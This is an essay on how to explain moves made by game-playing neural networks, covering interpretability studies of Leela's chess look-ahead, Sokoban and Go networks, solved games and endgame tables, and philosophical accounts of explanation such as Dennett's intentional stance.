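Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position where the knight move no longer works. The researcher then reruns the puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the original activations at that square held something the move depended on. The result depends heavily on the choice of alteration. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network's, in order to target whatever Leela has and the weaker network lacks. Patching can also miss information that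 the network stores in several places, since the intact copies may make up for the replaced one.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting a value to zero. It can be precise enough to cut the connection between two squares in a single attention head. But if zero never occurs there in normal play, the network may fail because its state is so unusual, not because it has lost the information. That would break Woodward's rule that an intervention on X must not affect Y except through X. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which studies a chess reasoning model, therefore treats an effect from a single kind of intervention as weak evidence and applies six kinds, of increasing severity.

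The last method reads an intermediate layer through the network's policy head. The researcher silences all the later layers and passes the activations to that head, which gives a probability for every move, as if the network ended there. This shows which move has the highest probability at each layer but not how it came to lead. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether such readings are meaningful in Leela by using them to select moves in chess games against each other. The rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1670 one layer from the end, and the full network reached 2268, so the intermediate readings produce recognisable, if weaker, chess.

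### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move in the example is the third.

Patching showed that the square that mattered most depended on the layer. In the early layers, it was the one where the altered position differed from the puzzle. In the middle layers it was the third move's landing square, h4 in the example, and in the last layers it was the first move's, g6. Replacing the activations at the third move's square in one middle layer did as much damage, on average, as cutting the winning move's probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing activations at the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle did only as much damage, on average, as cutting it from 50% to about 37%.

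One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting the head's connection between those two squares lowered the winning move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in over a tenth of the puzzles. That connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections at once had much less effect.

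Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from its landing square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the winning move's probability at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for a different piece had little effect. A probe identified the third move 92% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network, probes identified its landing square only 15% of the time, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

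Together, the probe and the cut connections make a good case that the network often picks the first move partly because of the third. The probe alone would have left open whether the network uses the third move, and without the probe, it would have been unclear whether the information carried by those connections concerns that move. Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the whole procedure, though, and they chose difficult positions where look-ahead was likely.

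Earlier experiments had tested only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles with an alternative line and found that disrupting the network's activations on the squares of one line often led it to choose the other. The paper also found look-ahead to the fifth move and, more faintly, to the seventh. Puzzlingly, probes can find the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching the squares of those replies has little direct effect.

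### Solutions that the last layers drop

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network in a paper first posted in August 2025 and since revised. When they applied the output head to each layer, they found that a middle layer often ranked the winning move first but the network ultimately played a different move. They call these positions forgotten puzzles. Using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required that, after the first move was played for it, the network would give each of its own later winning moves a probability above 50%.

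The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. The first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of the puzzles, the network's own value output gives a better chance of winning after the right move than after the one it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests on these positions and found that look-ahead still occurred. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the single connection did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095. In one mate in two, cutting it lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes correctly predicted the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

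The change happens very late. In 63.4% of the puzzles the winning move is still in front after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must be what puts another move ahead. To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the scoring terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, for things like king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m) \times \Delta c_m$$

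where $\pi(m)$ is the probability the layer gives to move *m*, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move raises the score for concept *c*. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves White's king safety by 10 points and 30% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is then 7 − 6 = 1 point. If the next layer splits them 90% to 10%, the preference rises to 7. Across real positions, the early and middle layers leaned towards attacking the enemy king and making threats. The later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

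This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested whether it was causal. They found the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way in the second-to-last layer, a method called steering. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 dropped solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

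The result supports their explanation, that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead, but doesn't quite prove it. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so making a network favor riskier moves should help it solve them, whatever caused its mistakes. The same push also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution to override. But it recovered a larger share, 62.4%, of the forgotten puzzles in that set, and pushes in random directions helped much less. The safety preference is probably a large part of the cause, but Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't found exactly how the network implements it.

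Another possible explanation is that the searches Leela's policy learned to copy had themselves favoured the quiet moves. The researchers ruled this out by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles, where it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training would therefore have taught the right move if such positions had come up. The last layer also helps overall, since the network plays about 600 rating points worse without it. Preferring safe moves presumably helps in most games but leads the network to miss the winning move in these unusual positions.

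In these 8,648 positions, Leela looks ahead and this raises the probability of the sacrifice, but the network still plays the quiet move. Look-ahead therefore can't explain why it chose the quiet move over the sacrifice. In 2024 it would have been natural to explain Leela's choices in sharp positions by saying that it looks ahead, but anyone who relied on that explanation here would predict the wrong move. Finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't explain the output until someone has traced the algorithm's effect through to the output and found what competes with it.

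### A missed mate in one

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the influences through a newer Leela network from start to finish. A single activation usually mixes several meanings, so they trained substitute components that imitate each layer with only a few units active at a time. These units, called features, are easier to label. One responds to squares that an enemy rook covers along a row, and another responds to the player's own pawns.

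In Lin and colleagues' main example, White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gives this move 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the bishop's signal from d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
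| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Delete the feature that registers the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

The rook result shows that an absence can help cause a move. The queen can mate on h7 partly because the rook doesn't guard that square, and when the researchers made the network represent h7 as guarded, the move lost most of its probability. The 0.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a feature at double strength removes more of it than was present.

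The pawn on g2 has the largest effect of all, although it has no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues think it makes the network overrate defence, which agrees with what Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network by other means. To check this, Lin and colleagues also altered the features that were supposed to carry the pawn's influence, but this moved the probabilities by less than four percentage points. The pawn clearly matters, but how it matters is still poorly explained.

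### Sokoban and Go

The most complete mechanism so far comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Rewriting the box and player channels made the network take a different step in 88% of cases.

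The researchers could also explain roughly how the plan forms. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative numbers at the walls cut off paths that don't work. The researchers used this explanation to make a new prediction. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level when they strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4.

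Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that this network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. These steps achieve nothing on the board, so we have to look at how the program works to explain them.

Researchers have had less success with Go. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero, an open copy of the AlphaGo Zero design with 40 layers of 256 channels, handles ladders. A ladder is a zigzag chase in which the attacker captures everything at the edge of the board unless one of the defender's stones stands in the way. Leela Zero gives the chasing move a probability of about 40% when the path is clear and 3.4% when a stone blocks it. Replacing the numbers in one channel in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of that difference.

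Activity in some other channels appeared to trace the ladder step by step, as it might if the network were looking ahead, but altering these channels did not change how the network evaluated the ladder. They resemble Salmon's spot of light on the wall, which seems to travel but carries no causal influence from one place to the next. Du concluded that the network probably uses simple rules to evaluate ladders.

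More recent work on Go also studies the program only through its inputs and outputs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) queries KataGo and uses the outputs to measure "strategic tension" on the board. This method can show which stones affect the program's output, but not what happens inside the program to produce it.

### How much detail to give

A full causal account of one Leela evaluation would involve about 100 million parameters, and in a game the program evaluates many positions before each move. Du had the tools to map everything involved in reading ladders, but decided that the map would be enormous and mean very little. An account too large for anyone to take in may be true without making the move any easier to understand.

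The usual reply is that a good causal explanation leaves out most of the causes. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet colour did cause the peck, but "because it was red" is the better explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. In Michael Strevens's procedure for finding such explanations, we start with a full causal model and remove details or make them less specific, as long as the model still entails the event. What remains is the explanation. For the ladder, this might be little more than "the network registered a stone in the chaser's path". That explanation leaves out thousands of numbers and loses about a fifth of the effect. Du also tried to explain how the channel comes to register the stone, but 154 components together reproduced only 31.5% of it.

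An abstract explanation, such as "Leela looks ahead", can leave out the detail that decided the move. So it too has to pass Woodward's test. Changing the abstract quantity should change the move as the explanation predicts, and different ways of making the same change should have the same effect.

Several explanations can pass at once. For a typical forgotten puzzle, they might look like this:

| Level | Why the network played the quiet move | What someone could do with the answer |
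|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete arithmetic | Reproduce the choice exactly |
| Layers | The final feed-forward step put the quiet move ahead of the sacrifice | Know where to intervene |
| Chess concepts | The late layers favour safety | Predict which positions will go wrong |
| Training | Safe moves were probably right in most training games | Choose better training games |

These answers don't compete, and nothing in the network makes one of them the real explanation. Whoever asks has to choose the level.

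At every level, though, these explanations address why the program chose the move. Sometimes they also show what makes the move good. In the knight sacrifice, the rook move that influenced the network is also the one that gives mate. But the pawn on g2 influenced the network just as surely, and it has nothing to do with the mate on h7. Distinguishing the two cases requires a chess player or an exact calculation.

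Each puzzle in the chess studies also had one winning line, so the researchers knew in advance which squares to test. In AlphaGo's position, by contrast, KataGo rates several moves about equally, and no single follow-up shows what Move 37 was for. Someone who examined KataGo's internals to explain why it suggests that move would first have to guess what to look for.

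## Explaining a move by what would follow from it

Players usually explain a move by the moves that would follow it, and rarely by its causes. A chess teacher asked why a sacrifice is good will say something like "because if Black takes, White gives mate". The studies of Leela's internals left that question to a chess player or an exact calculation.

### The value of a position

In a game without luck or hidden information, every position has an exact value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives the standard definition, called minimax:

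$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the final score}, & \text{if the game ends at } p \\ \max_m \left[-V(p \cdot m)\right], & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *p · m* is the position after move *m*, and every value is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The minus sign switches between the two players' viewpoints, since a position worth 8 points to White is worth −8 to Black. A move's value is therefore what the player who made it has after the opponent's best reply.

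Suppose Black can either save a weak group or invade White's corner. White has two replies to each, and then the game ends.

| Black's move | White's reply | Black's final margin |
|---|---|---|
| Save the group | Take the larger side | +3 |
| Save the group | Take the smaller side | +5 |
| Invade the corner | Block | −8 |
| Invade the corner | Play elsewhere | +20 |

If Black saves the group, White takes the larger side and Black wins by 3. If Black invades, White blocks and Black loses by 8. Saving the group is therefore the better move, and the position is worth 3 points to Black. Averaging over White's possible replies would be right only against an opponent who replied at random, and it would favour the invasion by 6 points to 4.

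The reason not to invade is that White can block. Once we know that saving the group secures 3 points and that the block defeats the invasion, we don't need to know that the result would be +20 if White played elsewhere. Programs use the same shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning. In an idealised tree with *b* moves at every turn and *d* turns, it reduces the number of positions to examine from about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, provided the program always tries the best move first. With 10 moves a turn and 20 turns, that is 10 billion positions instead of 100 billion billion. An explanation can leave out most of the tree, but what remains still grows exponentially with the length of the game.

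Some moves are good mainly because of what they prevent. *The cost of passing* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2023) measures how urgent a Go move is by using a program to estimate how many points the player would lose by passing instead. Suppose Black would win by 3 points with the best move, but after a pass White could kill Black's weak group and win by 10. Passing would then lose Black 13 points. This figure gives the size of the threat, but a player would still have to find out what the threat is to explain the move.

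### Whether the future explains the present

The invasion is bad because White *could* block it, which is already true when Black chooses. The explanation therefore doesn't use a later event to explain an earlier one, and the block never happens anyway, because Black doesn't invade. If the players abandoned the game straight after Black's move, or if White chose the wrong side and lost by 5, saving the group would have been right for the same reason. The explanation of why a program chose the move doesn't depend on later events either. When a possible rook move influenced Leela's choice, it did so through numbers already in the network.

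Facts about possible continuations follow from the rules and the position, so they are more like mathematical facts than causes. The philosopher Marc Lange argues that some explanations of ordinary events are mathematical in this way. A mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. A full description of what she did would not show that every other way of handing them out would also have failed. Similarly, nobody has ever checkmated a lone king with just a king and a knight, because no arrangement of those three pieces is checkmate.

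Mathematical proofs can also differ in how much they explain. If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A computer can prove this by trying every arrangement. A shorter proof uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. Mark Steiner, a philosopher of mathematics, held that an explanatory proof shows how a result depends on some characteristic property, so that we can vary the property and see what changes. The colouring proof passes this test because it also rules out a covering when we remove any other two squares of the same colour, whereas the computer's search proves only the original case.

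A minimax tree looks much more like the computer's list.

### Solved games

Researchers have worked out perfect play for some games, though they mean several different things when they call a game "solved".

| Level | What researchers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the start | Hex on its original 11 by 11 board: first player wins |
| Weak | Also a strategy that secures this result | Checkers and Othello: draws |
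| Semi-strong | Also the exact value and a best move after any mistakes by the opponent | Othello on a 6 by 6 board |
| Strong | The value and best play in every position that can arise | Connect Four: first player wins |

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and a draw is impossible. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) credits the mathematician John Nash with the proof that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible.

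This is a good explanation by Steiner's test, because it depends on an identifiable property of Hex. It would fail in chess, where being forced to move can be a disadvantage. But it doesn't explain any particular move. As of 2020, researchers had solved boards up to 10 by 10, but nobody had found a winning strategy for the original size.

More recently, Takizawa proved in *Othello is Solved* (2023) that perfect play in Othello on the standard 8 by 8 board leads to a draw, as expert players had expected. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which meant searching some 1.5 billion billion positions in all. Takizawa modified an existing program, Edax, and its author, Richard Delorme, approved the changes in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023).

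This weak solution guarantees at least a draw, but the program may not exploit an opponent's blunder. Positions in real games usually come after somebody's mistake, so a weak solution often doesn't show which move is best. A strong solution gives the best move in every position, but even Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions. The semi-strong solution of 6 by 6 Othello is a compromise. Takizawa needed to store only 97 million positions for perfect play against any opponent, though checking the result involves another 43 billion.

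The largest solved Go boards have 30 points. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) calculated the value of every board from four to 30 points except the longest one-row boards. They used a rule common in computer Go, that no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Their program solved 5 by 5, where Black wins all 25 points, in about a minute and a half. They estimate that 6 by 6 would take at least 50 days on the same machine. The work grows roughly tenfold for every two or three extra points. A full board has 361 points, so if that trend continued, the work would have to grow tenfold more than 100 more times to solve it.

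One of these solutions led to an explanation that people can follow without seeing the millions of positions that the search examined. An earlier program had found that Black captures everything on a 4 by 7 board, but it used a looser rule about repetition. Under the stricter rule, Black wins by only 12. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published line of perfect play and found a White reply that defeats it. If Black presses the attack, White captures a stone, and Black can't recapture because that would recreate an earlier position. Every other move that changes the board endangers Black's own group, so both players pass and White's group survives. Under the looser rule, Black's pass would have lifted the ban, and Black could then have recaptured and killed the group.

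### Perfect play without a plan

For decades, chess players have had tables for simple endgames that list the result of perfect play from every position with a given set of pieces. Programmers build a table backwards. They start with all the positions in which Black is checkmated, add those in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on. They do the same for Black's wins, and every position left over is a draw. Complete tables for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, have existed since 2018, and work on eight pieces continues.

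The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves to mate. With eight, Marc Bourzutschky found one of 584, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). The two figures measure different things. Bourzutschky counted the moves until a capture, a promotion or mate, because counting to mate can inflate a record. In the 549-move win, White turns a pawn into a knight after six moves, and the real difficulty lies in the ending that follows. (Both records ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

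Experts can't find a plan in these wins. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of an earlier record, 262 moves long, that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. In the 549-move win, White was closer to mate after each hundred moves, but to Krabbé the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves all looked equally far from a win. An obvious advantage doesn't always help either. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an ending in which White has extra material and a pawn close to promotion, but needs 273 moves to reach a clearly winning position.

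These endgames are a hard case for the view that a move is good because of what would follow from it. Everything that would follow is known, down to the last reply, and the derivation that Hempel and Oppenheim asked for exists, with the rules as its laws and the position as its conditions. Yet someone who has read the whole table may still be unable to tell whether White is making progress. That reader seems to lack an understanding that a better memory wouldn't supply, which is a reason to doubt that the moves are fully explained and people just can't take the explanation in.

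### Many facts from few patterns

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher proposed the unification account, which might supply what is missing. He argued that we explain things by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. On this account, the flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height because we can already derive the heights of things from how people made them, including things that cast no shadow, so a second pattern that derives heights from shadows would add nothing.

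Chess has patterns like this. Suppose White has a pawn on a4, Black's king is chasing it, and White's king is too far away to matter. Imagine a square on the board with one side running from the pawn to the far edge, so that its corners are a4, a8, e8 and e4. If it is Black's turn and the king is in the square or can step into it, it catches the pawn, and otherwise the pawn promotes. A table has a separate entry for each place the king might stand. The rule covers all of them, and with a new square it covers pawns elsewhere too. (A pawn that hasn't moved yet counts as one step further on, because its first move can be two steps.)

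On Kitcher's view, a concept like this explains a move, but a bare search tree does not. The concept has to work in positions other than those that suggested it, and researchers can test whether it does.

Most concepts in Go are less exact. Black wins all 25 points on a 5 by 5 board, but wins by only 4 on 5 by 6. A Go player would say that the bigger board gives White enough room to build a group that Black can't capture. The same idea fits other results of Kharma and Schintke, such as Black winning every point on 3 by 8 but winning by only 5 on 3 by 9. The concept unifies the results loosely, but the search is still needed to find exactly where the change comes. For example, the 3 by 8 and 4 by 6 boards both have 24 points, but Black wins by 24 on the first and by 8 on the second.

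Using Kitcher's account here invites an awkward objection. Minimax is a single pattern of argument that yields the value of every position in every game of this kind. If all that matters is deriving many facts from few patterns, the bare game tree is about as unified as an explanation could be.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a table with a best move for each of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal Go positions would not fit in the observable universe. A program that searches every continuation would give the same moves with very little code, but it would need an impossible amount of computing time. So for a pattern to help anyone understand a move, both its statement and the derivations from it have to be short. The pawn rule meets both conditions, while minimax has a short statement but enormous derivations. This seems a reasonable amendment to Kitcher's account, but it makes explanation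 depend partly on how much reasoning someone can do.

### Whether every good move has a short explanation

Perhaps some moves are good only because of the full tree of continuations, and no explanation is shorter than the search. The endgame tables are the most direct evidence for this, since people have studied some of the long wins for decades without finding a plan. But these are record-length wins, picked from trillions of positions for their length, and they may be unusually hard to explain. In simpler endings, such as king and rook against king, the perfect moves follow a plan that beginners learn.

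Egri-Nagy and Törmänen report that finding the winner in an arbitrary Go position is PSPACE-hard. This means that, as the board grows, the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. If every winning position had a short proof that someone could check quickly, all those problems would have such proofs too, which most computer scientists think is false. So on large enough boards, there are probably winning positions with no such proof. But the result concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't apply to any particular move on a 19 by 19 board. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also note that a perfect player might be able to avoid the hard positions.

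Known concepts aren't enough by themselves. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, wrote seven familiar tactics, such as giving check or forking the king and another piece, as logical rules. They applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games and compared the suggested moves with the top-rated moves of two chess programs. Five of the seven rules did better than random legal moves when judged against a program trained to play like a beginner, but all seven did worse than random when judged against Stockfish, a much stronger program. One likely reason is that the rules don't test whether the opponent can take the forking piece, which would make the fork useless. The experiment is weak evidence that better rules can't exist, because it used only seven patterns and looked one move ahead.

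A game's size alone doesn't determine how long an explanation has to be. Gardner's chess, played on a 5 by 5 board, is about as complex as checkers. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that it is a draw, and the proof is small enough for a person to check completely, which nobody could do for checkers. Neural networks also suggest that strong play doesn't require anything like the full table. A copy of Leela Zero's network takes up about 90 megabytes, though it doesn't play perfectly and people can't read it as an explanation.

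In *Challenge* (DanielFilan, 2021), an AI safety researcher challenged others to learn everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could, among other things, write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights. One commenter replied that the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is generally to run it. A person can understand the code for minimax, for example, and still have no idea which move it will choose. DanielFilan answered that the challenge concerns one program, not all algorithms, and that a description could be inexact as long as it captured the relevant details. Another commenter suggested testing whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professionals.

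Nobody knows whether every good move in Go has a short explanation. A failure to find a concept doesn't show that there isn't one, and no general method can find the shortest description of a set of facts. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that complex numbers once seemed extremely difficult and are now ordinary textbook material, but that doesn't guarantee the same for any particular move. The evidence shows at most that some good moves have short explanations that took a long search to find, as on the 4 by 7 board, and that others may have none.

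### What a principal variation leaves out

The principal variation a program shows is only one path through the tree. In the example with the weak group, it would be "Black saves the group, White takes the larger side". This path omits the block, which is the whole reason not to invade. A player who wanted to invade would learn more by playing the invasion on the screen and seeing how the program replies.

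The path can also depend on arbitrary choices. When all of one side's replies lose, they have the same value, so choosing which one to show requires another criterion. Kharma and Schintke choose the reply that took the most work to refute. In chess endgames, a table that counts moves to mate and one that counts moves to the next capture or promotion can give different winning moves for the same position.

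Even a well-chosen variation must stop somewhere, and the player has to see why its last position is good. If it ends with Black's king outside the pawn's square, a player who knows the rule of the square needs nothing more. A beginner would need to see the pawn promote, and perhaps the checkmate after that. The variation for Leela's knight sacrifice ends in mate, so anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow it. A variation from Move 37 would help only a player who can already judge its last position.

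Extending the variation doesn't always solve the problem. The 549-move win ends in checkmate, which every chess player recognises, but someone who understands that last position still can't see why the position 300 moves earlier was any closer to it.

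## Explaining a move by the program's aims and beliefs

When players can't follow a variation to a position they understand, they often explain a move by what the program wanted or believed, for example that KataGo wants the centre or thinks its corner is safe. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called explanations by purposes and intentions "Aristotelian", to distinguish them from causal explanations, which he called "Galileian". Medianovskyi and Pietarinen add that the person who receives an Aristotelian explanation must do some interpreting. The finding that a pawn on g2 changed Leela's choice is a Galileian explanation. An Aristotelian one is "It gave up the knight so that its rook could give mate", which helps only a listener who can see why someone who wanted to win would do that.

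### Three ways to predict a chess program

The best-known defence of explaining a program's moves by its aims and beliefs comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move, and describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

| Stance | What the predictor uses | What can go wrong | Who would use it |
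|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's physical state and the laws of nature | There is far too much to calculate | Someone repairing it |
| Design | The program's instructions, or what each part is for | The machine breaks down | Someone redesigning it |
| Intentional | The program's goals and information, and the best move given both | The machine breaks down, its design has a flaw, or the predictor can't find the best move | An opponent |

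The physical stance works well when the computer isn't plugged in, but it would be hopeless for predicting a chess move. Dennett thought that even in 1971 the best programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent therefore had to assume that the program was well designed for winning and work out the most rational move. Dennett calls the program's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. He doesn't claim that it "really" has either, only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. He writes that anyone may refuse to do so, but must then accept losing to the program.

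The case for treating a game program as an agent with reasons is that a very short description, that it is trying to win, covers so much of what it does. It captures, retreats, gives up pieces and moves its king into the corner, and these moves have little in common except that they help it to win. If the opponent blocks one route, the program takes another. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that we should explain behavior by beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. A game program seems to meet this condition easily. A thermostat doesn't, which would explain why it sounds wrong to say that it wants the room to be warm. We also ascribe aims to other people without inspecting their brains, and we can ascribe them to a program without supposing that it shares human hopes or pleasures. Dennett calls this "conceptually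 innocent anthropomorphizing", because it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action.

Part of Dennett's argument is out of date, since anyone can now predict KataGo's move from the design stance by running a copy of the program. But running a copy doesn't make the move any less puzzling, so a description in terms of the program's aims may still be useful.

### The queen that came out early

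Dennett later gave an example of an aim that nobody had written into the program. The designer of one chess program complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the rival program never represented any such rule, and the habit emerged from calculations about other things.

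Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes this passage and agrees that such descriptions are common and useful. But he objects that they can cover very different facts about a program, and he describes several ways the queen might come out early. Each possible cause suggests an experiment, though he doesn't discuss any.

| Why the queen comes out early | A change that should keep it at home |
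|---|---|
| A general rule gives the program the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece | Rate another piece above the queen |
| The program considers queen moves only if no lower-rated piece has a good enough move, and its scoring is too hard on quiet opening moves | Score opening moves less harshly |
| The program fights for the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents leave it no other way to protect its knights | Choose opponents who don't exploit this |
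| The program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early | Delete the instruction |

Cummins remarks that when good opponents force the program's queen out, the goal of bringing it out is really the opponent's. He does not attribute the belief that it should bring the queen out even to a program with an explicit instruction to do so. He thinks such a program merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. In his view, a belief must at least be represented in the system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to revision in light of evidence.

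By that standard, some beliefs are easier to ascribe to KataGo than others. Its estimate that a move gives Black a 58% chance of winning is a number in the search tree. The search uses this number to select which moves to explore next and revises it after further simulations, which is at least close to what Cummins asks for. The claim that KataGo believes the centre is important has no such support until someone finds a state inside the program that functions as that belief.

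A program may also fail to choose the move that its aim and evaluations support. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's evaluations nearly always favoured the right move, but a learned preference for safe play seems to have overridden them. Predictions of the network's choice based on its aim and evaluations would usually have been wrong. However, the network produces those evaluations only when someone enters the moves and runs it again, so it arguably didn't have the relevant belief when it chose. A full program with search collects such evaluations before it moves, so the intentional stance suits it better.

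### Predicting the result but not the move

Dennett saw that his method fails if the person predicting isn't as good as the computer at finding the best move, and no person is as good as a superhuman program.

The difficulty is usually associated with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about, roughly, the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies the point to Deep Blue, the program that won the 1997 chess match. If you could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making them yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that you predict the moves without a machine's help, so running a copy of Deep Blue doesn't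 count. The point also doesn't hold in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, asks what it means to believe that a chess player is very good. He compares the former world champion Garry Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't strong enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change those guesses, but it does let him predict who will win.

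Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is identical for the two programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found a strong move that you underrated. You should expect to do better if RandomBlue plays such a move, because it has probably drawn a bad one.

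The commentator who double-checked his screens after Move 37 was in effect deciding between these two reactions. If someone had misplaced the stone, the move was probably good news for Lee. If AlphaGo had really chosen P10, its strangeness was a reason to think that Black stood better than it seemed.

One reader objected in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* that coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time, but the coin isn't aiming at anything. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that a rolling ball "wants" to minimise its potential energy in much the same sense. The difference seems to be that a program can recover from interference. After losing a piece, it adapts its play to the new position and often wins anyway. If someone sets the first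 1,000 coins to tails, the later tosses don't make up for it, and a ball that rolls into a hollow stays there.

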